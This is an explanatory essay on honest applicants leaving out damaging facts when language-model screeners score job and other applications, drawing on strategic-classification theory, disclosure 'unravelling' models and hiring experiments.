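# Strategic omission by honest applicants facing language-model gatekeepers

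## What honest omission is, and where language models now screen people

Strategic omission means leaving out a true fact because stating it would lead to a worse decision for the applicant. People who apply for jobs, loans, university places or public benefits have always done it. A job candidate leaves an illness off a CV, or a benefits claimant does not mention a partner who stays most nights. In the past, a recruiter, a clerk or a fixed scoring formula assessed their applications. Now a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, may do so. A screener is a language model that scores, ranks or decides on applications, either alone or before a human reviews them.

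If screeners score people higher for leaving facts out than for disclosing them, honest people have a reason to say less, and institutions decide on poorer information. But some of the facts people leave out are ones the institution should not consider. So it matters whether screeners do reward omission, whether their designers can prevent it, and when omission is legitimate.

### Lies, misleading statements, refusals and silence

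An applicant might have a 14-month gap in her career caused by illness. She lies if she writes that she spent the time running a business. She misleads if she writes that she "took time to travel" when she travelled for two weeks and was ill for the rest, because she chose true words to create a false belief. She refuses to answer if the form asks for the reason and she ticks "prefer not to say". She is silent on a matter nobody asked about if the form doesn't ask for the reason and she lists her jobs with their dates.

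An honest applicant states nothing false but may choose which true facts to state. The clear cases of honest omission are declining to answer a question and not volunteering information that wasn't requested. Misleading statements also contain nothing false, and the line between them and honest omission is not sharp. Suppose an applicant was out of work from March 2023 to May 2024. A CV that gives only years hides the gap, because it shows one job ending in 2023 and the next beginning in 2024. Whether that counts as silence or as misleading depends largely on whether the form asked for months.

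Whoever reads a form can see when an applicant refuses to answer a question, but may have no sign that the applicant left out something the form didn't ask about. The applicant with dated jobs falls between these cases, because the dates reveal the gap but not its cause. Automated interviews may move more people from silence to refusal, because they can include questions about what a CV leaves out. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Fortune*, citing a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, that AI had interviewed around 63% of US job-seekers.

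### Facts that matter and still cost points

A fact is morally relevant when it bears on what the applicant is owed, or on what the institution or third parties are entitled to know. But institutions score applicants on what the institutions want from them, such as output, reliability or repayment, so a fact can lower an applicant's score regardless of what anyone is owed. A penalized fact is one that lowers the score when the applicant states it.

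A deaf programmer needs captions in her interview. The employer is obliged to provide them but can do so only if she mentions her deafness, and mentioning it may lower her communication score.

A man who served a sentence for burglary ten years ago applies for a warehouse job. He can fairly ask the employer to consider how he has lived since. If the job involved holding keys to other people's homes, those people could also fairly ask the employer to consider the burglary.

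A nurse reported her own dosing error, and her hospital changed its labelling because of it. Her next employer has good reason to want to know this. But a colleague who made the same error and kept quiet has a clean record, so a screener that marks the nurse down for the error she reported ranks the less candid colleague higher.

A researcher submits a paper for which an AI agent wrote the code and ran the analysis. Readers need to know this to judge how closely to check the work, but reviewers may think less of the paper if they know.

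Whether each of these people may rightly keep quiet is an ethical question, and the size of the penalty does not answer it.

### The disclosure penalty and the silence penalty

The disclosure penalty is an applicant's score when she leaves the fact out minus her score when she states it. The silence penalty is an applicant's score when she states that nothing is wrong minus her score when she says nothing. The example below illustrates both with invented numbers for the applicant with the 14-month gap.

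| What the application contains about the gap | Score (invented) | Result with a cutoff of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that there was no health problem | 75 | Goes forward |
| Dates only, no cause | 71 | Goes forward |
| Illness given as the cause | 64 | Rejected |

The disclosure penalty is 71 − 64 = 7 points, and the silence penalty is 75 − 71 = 4 points. She would have to lie to score 75, so her honest options are 71 and 64. The cutoff lies between them, so she reaches the next round only if she stays silent. The 75 still affects her because healthy applicants with similar gaps can earn it truthfully and compete with her for the same places.

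As long as the two explicit statements keep their scores of 75 and 64, the silence and disclosure penalties add up to 11, so lowering the score for silence raises the silence penalty and reduces the disclosure penalty by the same amount. She gets through by staying silent only if the silence penalty is 7 or less. At 8, silence would score 67 and she would fail either way. At 11, silence would score 64, the same as explaining, so she would lose nothing by explaining. The result also depends on the cutoff, and with a cutoff of 60 she would go forward whatever she wrote.

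Human recruiters say they treat employment gaps with some patience. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building software, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers for its *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026). It found that 63% thought an unexplained gap raises questions but warrants an explanation, while 12% treated it as a significant negative. In the same survey, 43% called a long or unexplained gap a red flag. These figures don't cover how managers respond when the explanation is illness.

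### How a model screener works

The simplest automated filter is a fixed rule. *Key findings* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the yes-or-no "kill questions" that some employers put at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. The system filters out anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule without considering anything.

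A points formula, such as a simple credit scorecard, is similar but has more parts. Somebody has written down which fields count and by how much. The formula can penalize only facts it has fields for, so if it has no field for health, an applicant who mentions an illness in a covering letter loses no points.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how a language model screens applications. The organization supplies the job requirements, the rules for advancing or rejecting an applicant based on the assessment, and a list of who may grant exceptions. Software collects the application and gives the model its full text along with those instructions. The model returns a judgment in the form the organization has chosen, which may be a shortlist-or-reject decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a choice between two candidates, a ranking of several, or a rubric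 that marks each qualification present, absent or unclear. A recruiter then reviews the output, or another program acts on it.

Nobody has written down how much each sentence in an application counts. The instructions may name the qualifications, but anything in the text can affect the model's output, including an unrequested remark about illness. Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and had four models judge each one 20 times. For a backend software engineer, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When the same model had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version, even the one missing three required qualifications.

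Scores from different models are not on a common scale. The cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 64 can accompany a yes from one model and a no from another. One model's scores can also differ widely for nearly identical résumés. Two copies of a weakened IT résumé that differed only in the surname scored 55 and 78 with GPT-OSS-120B, although the researchers found no significant pattern by caste across the surnames they tried. A seven-point difference between two scores is therefore poor evidence of a disclosure penalty, and researchers have to average over many applications to measure one. They also cannot rely on the models' stated reasons, because Roy and colleagues found that these often diverged from the models' decisions.

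*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard for how this weighing should come out. It divides a candidate's attributes into those relevant to the job and those that are not. A candidate who has all of a rival's relevant attributes and at least one more should win, and two candidates with identical relevant attributes should count as equal. By this standard, a past illness that no longer affects the work should carry no disclosure penalty. The models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, did not reliably treat equally qualified candidates as equal. They were better at identifying the stronger candidate, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified one in 96% of pairs. The standard leaves open who decides which attributes are relevant, and most of the dispute over a conviction or a reported error is about that decision.

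Missing information needs a separate rule. Anyone who writes a scoring formula has to decide how to score a blank, but an employer can run a model screener without making that decision. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment systems, argue that a screener should mark each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown. Missing evidence should stay unknown and should not be silently treated as a negative fact. They propose this as a design principle and report no test of it. Roy and colleagues' rubric results suggest that it would be hard to follow, because a model must first notice that something is missing. When the researchers deleted required qualifications, the models' detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

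### How widely institutions use them

Figures on "AI in hiring" mix language models with much older technology. Zhao and Wei date the use of language models in recruitment from 2023. Earlier systems used keyword search over categories maintained by hand, then rankings learned from clicks and applications, then neural networks that matched résumés to job descriptions. Working systems usually keep parts of all of these. In some, a language model only extracts the requirements from a job description, and a smaller model ranks the applicants. A manager who tells a survey that the company screens with AI could mean any of these systems.

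The highest estimates of AI use in hiring tend to come from companies that sell something to recruiters or job-seekers. In the Resume Genius survey, 58% of hiring managers said they use AI to screen résumés and applications, up from 35% in 2025, though the company calls the comparison between years directional only. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on another poll by the same company, in which 79% of 1,000 managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring. Only 35% named screening or ranking, about as many as named scheduling interviews, which shows how much the headline number depends on the question. Castleman and colleagues qualify a figure of roughly 90% of employers with "allegedly" and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

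Other sources give lower numbers. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it anywhere in human resources. Much of this use was for routine work such as résumé parsing and interview scheduling. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter these systems is probably higher than the share of employers who use them.

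*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers, found that AI use "remains modest" at every stage of hiring and is higher for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones. In Europe, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, so at most that share used it to hire.

These figures suggest that at the start of 2026 a minority of employers, more often large ones, used some kind of AI to process applications, and that the number was growing. A smaller, unknown share used a language model to score them. Castleman and colleagues hypothesize that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them to the task.

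Employers that use automated tools can leave much of the hiring decision to them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on voluntary conversations with over 30 UK employers, one of which receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 early-career roles. The regulator concluded that many employers with automated recruitment likely rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Some of them believed the tools were only supporting human judgment.

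Applicants see little of this. Only 35% of the managers in the Resume Genius survey said their company always discloses when it uses AI to evaluate candidates, and 20% said it uses AI without any disclosure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes systems assembled from several vendors' parsers, ranking algorithms and thresholds. Employers often cannot inspect these parts, and applicants have no access to the scoring methods. Some applicants do not know that the screening is automated. The woman with the 14-month gap would have to choose between silence and candour without knowing that the choice changes her score by seven points, or what the cutoff is.

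Hiring is the best-documented field, as Sharma and Molamohammadi note, and the evidence for lending, university admissions and public benefits is far thinner. Lenders and benefit agencies have long used statistical scores and eligibility rules, so a count of automated decisions in those fields does not show how many involve a language model. Roy and colleagues cite an audit that tested language models on lending and triage decisions. Such tests show how a model would treat borrowers or patients if an institution used it as a screener, but they do not establish that any bank or hospital does so.

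## The view that silence pays

On this view, an applicant who leaves out a damaging fact gets a better result than one who states it, so anyone who understands the screener will say less. The argument comes from strategic classification, the study of how people respond to a decision rule by changing the inputs it uses. Most of that research concerns people who spend money or effort to look better. Leaving out a sentence takes almost no money or effort, so the temptation should be greater.

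### How applicants respond to a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could, without lying, fill the attic with books that nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage, and honest omission fits that definition.

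They model the situation as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which assigns an outcome to every possible application. An applicant whose true features are x then submits the report x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. In their version f equals 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. An applicant facing rejection changes her report only if she can reach an accepted one for less than 2, and she picks the cheapest. An applicant whom the rule already accepts changes nothing.

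A decision-maker who knows the costs can plan for this. The school can demand more books than it cares about. Because books cost money, it can set the number so that only families who met the original standard will find it worth buying the rest.

### Why omission is a special case

An omission produces x′ by removing something from x. Some removals make an application false, such as deleting "assistant" from "assistant manager". An honest applicant can therefore choose only an x′ in which every remaining statement is true.

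Deleting a sentence takes a few seconds, so the cost term nearly vanishes and the school's defence has nothing to work with. Omission pays whenever

f(x′) > f(x)

for some complete application x and some honest shortening x′. The woman with the 14-month gap meets this condition, with 71 for the dates alone against 64 for the explanation. If f stands for the decision and not the score, she meets it only when the cutoff falls between the two, as 68 does.

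Some omissions do have a price. The deaf programmer can hide her deafness only by sitting through an interview without captions.

Omission also escapes the main deterrent against lying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the model. In one example, an applicant can win acceptance by earning a credential, which reduces her payoff by 0.6, or by misreporting her assets, which reduces it by 0.2. If an audit catches her misreporting, she loses a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss from being caught is 0.1, which brings the total for misreporting to 0.3, so she misreports. With a 40% chance, the total is 1.0, so she earns the credential. In general, applicants stop faking once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is at least as large as the advantage of faking, which in this example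 happens at 20%.

An applicant who stays silent on something nobody asked about has broken no rule and made no claim for an auditor to check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti do not discuss this case, but the model implies that audits aimed at false statements do not deter this kind of silence. Such audits may even lead some people to omit facts instead of lying. The woman with the gap could score 75 by falsely denying any health problem, but with a cutoff of 68 the lie gains her nothing over silence, and she could be caught.

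### Free text comes with no guarantee

The step from this condition to language models rests on an argument, and no experiment described in this section establishes it. The argument starts with the designer of a points formula, who can drop the health field or give a blank the same points as the worst answer, so that nobody gains by leaving the field empty. If the formula adds up points from 30 fields, she has 30 fields to check.

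A model screener has no list of fields. Cutting sentences from a 20-sentence application can produce more than a million shorter versions. To remove the incentive to omit information, the screener would have to avoid scoring any honest shortened version above the original, for every applicant. Developers train language models to predict text and follow instructions. Neither goal includes this requirement, although a developer could add it through further training. If a model's training text presents illness or a conviction as a bad sign in a worker, mentioning either may lower an applicant's score.

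Evidence that model scores change for reasons nobody intended gives the argument some support. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations. They rewrote each résumé to be wordier, differently structured, polished in the style of AI writing, or garbled as if by faulty file conversion, and discarded any version that changed the underlying evidence. They had six small open models score the résumés and compared pairs of candidates before and after the rewriting. The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. With two keyword-matching formulas, it changed in only 4% and 5% of cases, but the rewrites kept many of the key phrases, which favoured the formulas.

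These models are much weaker than the current leading ones, and larger models may be more consistent. The experiment kept all the relevant facts in, so it does not test omission. It does make it harder to assume that a screener's score depends only on the facts in an application, and even if the score did, that would not guarantee that the screener doesn't reward omission.

### Résumé whitening

Job-seekers left things out for this reason well before language models read their applications. In *Whitened résumés*, Kang and colleagues (2016) studied members of racial minorities who conceal or play down racial cues when applying for work. Some of the university students they interviewed refused to do this, while others considered it essential.

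The researchers then sent fictitious résumés to real US employers and counted the callbacks. Removing racial cues from both the name and the listed experience more than doubled the callback rate for Black applicants, from about 10% to about 25%. For Asian applicants, the rate rose from about 12% to 21%.

In a laboratory experiment, minority job-seekers whitened their résumés less when a job posting presented the employer as valuing diversity. But in the test with real employers, such statements were not associated with less discrimination against unwhitened résumés. Applicants who trusted the statements therefore revealed more and faced the same penalty as elsewhere.

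The callback figures may overstate the effect of omission, because whitening includes changing the first name on the résumé as well as removing a membership or an award, and presenting a different name goes further than leaving a fact out. The study also measured employers' reactions before language models were used for screening. Some evidence suggests that models react to the same cues. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, most models picked one of two equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time when the résumés signalled race or gender, although they had the option of choosing neither.

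### Who loses when only some people omit

Candid applicants lose first, because they rank below people with the same history who kept quiet. Other applicants can lose too, because an institution that expects people to improve their applications strategically can protect itself by raising the bar for everyone, including honest applicants. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this harm as the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. They prove that, in their model, an institution that raises the bar against strategic behaviour to make its decisions more accurate always increases the social burden.

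The burden is also unequal. Milli and colleagues consider two equally qualified groups, where any given improvement burdens one group κ times as much as the other. The difference between the groups' burdens is then κ − 1 times the better-off group's burden, so it grows as the bar rises.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer regards past illness as relevant and wants to keep out applicants who reach a score of 71 by not mentioning theirs. It raises the cutoff from 68 to 72. Half of its qualified applicants score 75 and are unaffected. The other half score 70, so they passed before but now need two more points. Gaining a point takes one day's work on the application for those with a careers adviser and three days for those without.

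| Cutoff | Average burden with an adviser | Average burden without an adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 72 | 1 day | 3 days | 2 days |

Here κ is 3, so the difference is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2 days. The higher cutoff is also a clumsy remedy, because the silent applicants at 71 need only one more point and can reach it more easily than the qualified applicants at 70. Milli and colleagues' proof assumes that any change that makes a person look more likely to succeed takes effort, and that larger improvements take more. It therefore covers the extra work everyone else must do to meet the higher cutoff, but not the nearly effortless deletion that prompted the employer to raise the cutoff.

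In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under an assumed cost for each point gained, raising the lending threshold widened the difference in burden between the two groups.

Differences in how easily applicants can improve their features also affect who gets in. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) analyses a decision-maker who must apply one rule to two groups, one of which (the advantaged group) can do this more easily. A bar high enough to keep out all unqualified members of the advantaged group also keeps out some qualified members of the disadvantaged group, while a lower bar lets in some unqualified members of the advantaged group. In the model, every bar worth considering wrongly accepts only people from the advantaged group and wrongly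 rejects only people from the disadvantaged group. Subsidising the disadvantaged group does not always fix this. In some cases, the decision-maker adjusts its rule in response and both groups end up worse off.

They count anything that makes adapting harder as a cost, not only money. For omission, much depends on whether a person can hide the fact. The woman with the gap can delete a sentence, but the man with the burglary conviction cannot hide it if the form asks about convictions, because a refusal to answer is visible. A screener that penalizes both facts will in practice mostly penalize people whose facts are hard to hide.

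Whether the institution also loses depends on what the applicant omits. If the employer needs to know about the burglary, each successful omission leads to a worse decision. If the institution was wrong to count the illness, the silent applicant has corrected that mistake in her own case, but the candid applicant is still harmed by it.

### Applicants who do not know the rule

Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants know the decision rule, but applicants screened by a language model almost never do. This is a serious objection to their strategic model when changes take a lot of time or effort, because few people will spend months on an improvement that may not affect the decision.

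This argument has less force against omission. The woman with the gap needs only a view about which version will score higher, not knowledge of the cutoff, because a score of 71 clears every cutoff that 64 clears and some that 64 does not. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who have only beliefs about the rule and who choose the report with the best expected chance of acceptance, minus the cost of the change. Suppose she sees a 40% chance that mentioning the illness would lose her the place and a 10% chance that leaving the gap unexplained would. Silence then improves her chances by 30 percentage points. Because silence takes almost no effort, even a slight suspicion that illness counts against her would be enough to make her leave it out.

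Applicants can also get advice from language models. In Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), *How Strategic Agents Respond*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised simulated applicants in five settings that included hiring and public assistance. Without seeing the decision rule, the models told each applicant how to divide effort among features such as education and self-reported coding experience. On average, their advice raised scores in most settings about as much as the standard theory predicts for applicants who respond to the rule itself. The study did not ask the models what applicants should leave out, though that is an easier question to ask a chatbot than how to divide effort over a year.

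But knowledge of the rule spreads unevenly. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models applicants who work out a hidden rule from the applications and scores of people in their own group. They can learn only about features that vary within that group. If nobody in a person's circle has ever mentioned an illness in an application, she cannot learn from their experience how much mentioning one hurts her chances. People whose friends work in recruitment would be more likely to know.

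Publishing more about the rule does not reliably close such gaps. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study two groups that see the same imprecise version of a rule, where one group can adapt more easily than the other. When applicants allow for the imprecision, the difference between the groups is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. When they treat the version they see as exact, the group that adapts more easily can do worse than the other, because its members put a lot of effort into changes that bring them little.

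An applicant can make the corresponding mistake by omitting a fact that would have helped. The nurse who leaves out the dosing error she reported may lose credit with an employer who values such reporting. The woman who leaves her gap unexplained could also be making a mistake, if the screener treats an unexplained gap as a sign of something worse than a past illness.

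## The view that silence is read as bad news

A reader who knows that applicants leave out damaging facts can think less of an applicant who stays silent. Anyone whose history is better than the reader suspects then has a reason to describe it. Economists developed this argument in the early 1980s for sellers who know more than their buyers about what they are selling. In the strongest version of the argument, applicants gain nothing by leaving facts out, and nearly all of them disclose without being required to.

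### How silence unravels

Suppose an employer would value five applicants at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points if it knew everything about them. Each is equally likely to turn up, can prove her value at no cost and cannot lie. The employer cannot tell silent applicants apart, so it values each of them at the average for all who stay silent.

If all five applicants stay silent, their average worth is 60. The applicants worth 80 and 100 do better by disclosing, which lowers the average among the rest to 40. The applicant worth 60 then does better by disclosing too, and the average falls again.

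| Applicants still silent | Value of silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Economists call this chain of inference unravelling. At the end, the applicant worth 20 receives 20 whether or not she discloses anything, so her disclosure penalty is zero, while every other applicant would lose by staying silent.

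Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this does not depend on competition. His seller has no rivals and will never deal with the buyer again, so he has every reason to mislead. He sells a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. If he says it holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

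The same reasoning applies to vague answers. If the woman with the 14-month gap gives only the years, 2023 and 2024, her gap could be anything from a few days to almost two years. A reader as suspicious as Grossman's buyers would assume almost two years, so she would be better off giving the months.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them. His proof compares averages and does not need the separate rounds. In the example of the five applicants, nobody will accept a valuation below her true value, because she can always disclose it. The employer values each report at the average true value of the people who make it, so its valuations must average 60, the same as the true values. If any applicant were valued above her true value, another would have to be valued below hers to keep that average,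 so every applicant is valued at exactly her true value.

In the invented example, the woman's application scores 75 if she denies a health problem, 71 if she gives only dates and 64 if she mentions her illness. If applicants with such gaps differ only in health, 71 is the right score for silence when about 64% of the silent applicants are healthy, since 0.64 × 75 + 0.36 × 64 is about 71. But every healthy applicant could gain four points by saying they were healthy. As they do, ill applicants make up more of the silent group, and its score should fall towards 64. The woman would then miss the cutoff of 68 whether or not she mentioned her illness, because unravelling lowers the score for silence without raising the score for disclosing an illness.

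### What the argument assumes

The result holds only if the reader can check the fact, disclosing it is free, the reader knows that every applicant has such a fact to disclose, and the reader infers bad news from silence.

Grossman had in mind facts like the weight of a diamond, which a seller can guarantee in writing because anyone can weigh the stone afterwards. A burglary conviction is nearly as easy to check, since courts keep records. Good health is much harder to prove. If an employer cannot check whether an applicant was healthy during a gap, people who were ill can say they were healthy too. The statement is then no longer worth 75 points, and healthy applicants cannot use it to stand out.

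Disclosure can also be unpleasant, even when it takes no time or money. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2021), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, surveyed US workers and found that 51% agreed they were "fundamentally uncomfortable" answering when a potential employer asked about past pay. In their model, unravelling stops where the gain from disclosing no longer outweighs the burden. Suppose that burden is equivalent to losing 15 points for each of the five applicants. Those worth 60 or more still disclose. The applicant worth 40 would be left with 25, so she prefers to stay silent alongside the applicant worth 20 and receive their average of 30.

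A reader's limited attention weakens the inference in another way. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a recruiter reading a one-page CV could assume that an unlisted project was no better than the weakest one listed, but she would have no reason to assume it was a disaster.

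### When some applicants have nothing to disclose

Job applications often don't meet the condition that every applicant has something to disclose. Most applicants have no burglary conviction, and many career gaps have nothing to do with illness. Milgrom noted that his result assumes the buyer can detect concealment, and suggested a model without that assumption as a next step.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers, who may withhold an earnings forecast that would move the share price. Jiang (2019) explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that Dye's manager may have no information, and that a manager who has some can pretend to have none. Shareholders who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is withholding information or has none.

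To see the effect, add five more applicants to the original five. The newcomers have nothing to disclose, cannot prove it, and are worth 60 on average. Suppose that the applicants worth 20 and 40 stay silent and those worth 60, 80 and 100 disclose. The silent group then has seven members, and its average value is

(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7 = 360 / 7 ≈ 51.4.

Unravelling stops partway because no applicant would gain by switching between silence and disclosure. The applicants worth 20 and 40 would fall from 51.4 to their actual worth if they disclosed, which gives them disclosure penalties of 31.4 and 11.4 points. Those worth 60, 80 and 100 would fall to about 51.4 if they stopped disclosing.

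A naive reader, who does not ask why an applicant is silent, would still value silence at 60, so the same two applicants would gain 40 and 20 points by keeping quiet. Scepticism reduces the reward for omission but cannot remove it, and what remains is taken from the five applicants with nothing to disclose. Each of them is worth 60 on average but receives 51.4. Together they lose about 43 points, the same amount the two concealers gain.

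The reward for silence depends heavily on how many people have nothing to disclose. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions.

| Share of applicants with nothing to disclose | Value of silence | Who gains by omission | Disclosure penalty for the applicant worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | Nobody | 0.0 |
| 10% | 34.3 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 20 and 40 | 31.4 |
| 90% | 58.7 | 20 and 40 | 38.7 |

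Omitting a fact helps an applicant most when few applicants have such a fact to disclose. When 90% have nothing to disclose, even a fully rational reader values silence almost as highly as a naive reader does.

A direct question can restart the unravelling. If the form asks about convictions and the employer can check the answers, people with clean records say "none" and leave the silent group. Most of those who still decline to answer then have something to report. According to Jiang, silence is protected when the reader is unsure how much evidence the applicant has and the applicant cannot prove that she has none. The second condition no longer holds when the employer can check an answer of "none".

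Leaving out too much can backfire even when the audience cannot tell whether anything is missing. Jiang's main example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can drop the earliest results and show only the later ones. In Jiang's model, managers still sometimes include early losses they could have dropped. If every manager with poor results showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly poor results would do better to show them all. By the same logic, an applicant might gain by leaving one weak early job off her CV but lose by leaving off most of her career.

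### How human readers respond to silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game much like the example with five applicants. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling were complete, only players with a 1 would leave the report blank, and the other player would always guess 1 when the report was blank.

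The players who held the numbers reported favourable ones and withheld unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not sceptical enough about blank reports unless they received repeated feedback. The first group's beliefs about how the guessers would respond were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

The guessers in this game knew that the other player had a number, so they could not attribute a blank report to a lack of information, as Dye's shareholders can. They inferred too little from the blank. Recruiters may do the same, because they seldom learn what a rejected applicant left out and so get little feedback that might correct them.

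Professional recruiters did draw negative inferences in a field experiment on past pay. Between 2016 and late 2021, 21 US states and 21 other jurisdictions banned employers from asking applicants about their salary history, to keep past inequalities out of new salaries. To study such bans, Agan and colleagues hired 256 recruiters to assess 2,048 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know the applicants were fictitious. The researchers randomly varied whether the form asked about pay, whether each applicant disclosed it, and the amount.

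In the published version of the study, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) report that recruiters saw applicants who did not disclose their pay as lower in quality and in a weaker bargaining position. The recruiters penalized silent women less than silent men. The 2021 version suggests that this is because women at every salary level are less comfortable than men disclosing their pay, so a woman's silence is weaker evidence that she earns little.

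The 2021 version also found that silent applicants received more callbacks, though lower salary offers. Each extra dollar of disclosed pay raised recruiters' estimate of an applicant's competing offers by 77 cents, but raised the most they would pay her by only 65 cents, so well-paid applicants looked like poor value. The callback result deserves less weight than the negative inferences, which appear in both versions, because the published abstract does not mention it. If it holds, an applicant with a high salary should withhold it if she cares most about getting an interview and disclose it if she cares most about the offer. Unravelling requires the reader and the applicant to agree on which facts are bad news, and they may not agree about pay.

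Banning employers from asking about past pay does not stop applicants from volunteering it. *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2020) reports a survey of US workers in which 25% always disclosed their pay, 17% never did, and 58% disclosed it only when asked. A later study by the same economists, *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024), found that 28% volunteered it even where a ban applied. If the volunteers are mostly well paid, employers can infer that the others earn less, which puts pressure on everyone to disclose. But the inference should be modest, because three-quarters of workers in the 2020 survey stayed silent when nobody asked, and many of them must earn ordinary salaries.

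Silence can also lead readers to rely on their beliefs about an applicant's group. Many US states and cities bar employers from asking about convictions on the initial application form, a policy known as Ban the Box after the tick-box it removes. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such policies took effect. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one than applicants with one. Among employers that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before it was removed and 43% more afterward.

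Agan and Starr think the most likely explanation is that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of real racial differences in conviction rates. The earlier table shows how beliefs about a group can change the value a reader places on silence. A reader who thinks 90% of the group has nothing to disclose values silence at 58.7, while one who puts the share at half values it at 51.4. Black applicants with clean records lost most from the change, because the form no longer gave them a place to say their records were clean. The policy imposed this silence, so the result is weak evidence about how employers treat people who choose to omit something, but it does show that concealing a fact from a reader can leave some innocent people worse off.

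Applicants can also misjudge which facts count against them. Many US colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their admissions test scores. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds submitted their scores too rarely at one elite college. Those who submitted scores had a 10.2% chance of admission, compared with 2.9% for those who did not. Among high achievers who would be the first in their family to attend college, submitting a score multiplied the chance of admission by 2.4.

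Applicants chose whether to submit scores, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. But the researchers also found that elite colleges judge scores in light of an applicant's background, so a score below a college's usual range can still count as strong. Some applicants evidently mistook a helpful score for a harmful one. In the five-applicant example, applicants with helpful facts disclose them at once because they know how silence will be judged, while real applicants have to guess.

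### What the view predicts for a model screener

A researcher can test this view on a language model by submitting the three versions of the woman's application and comparing their scores. If the model treats silence as the worst case, the version that gives only the dates should score about the same as the one that discloses the illness, and the disclosure penalty should be close to zero. If it treats silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, the dates-only version should score about the same as the denial, and the silence penalty should be close to zero.

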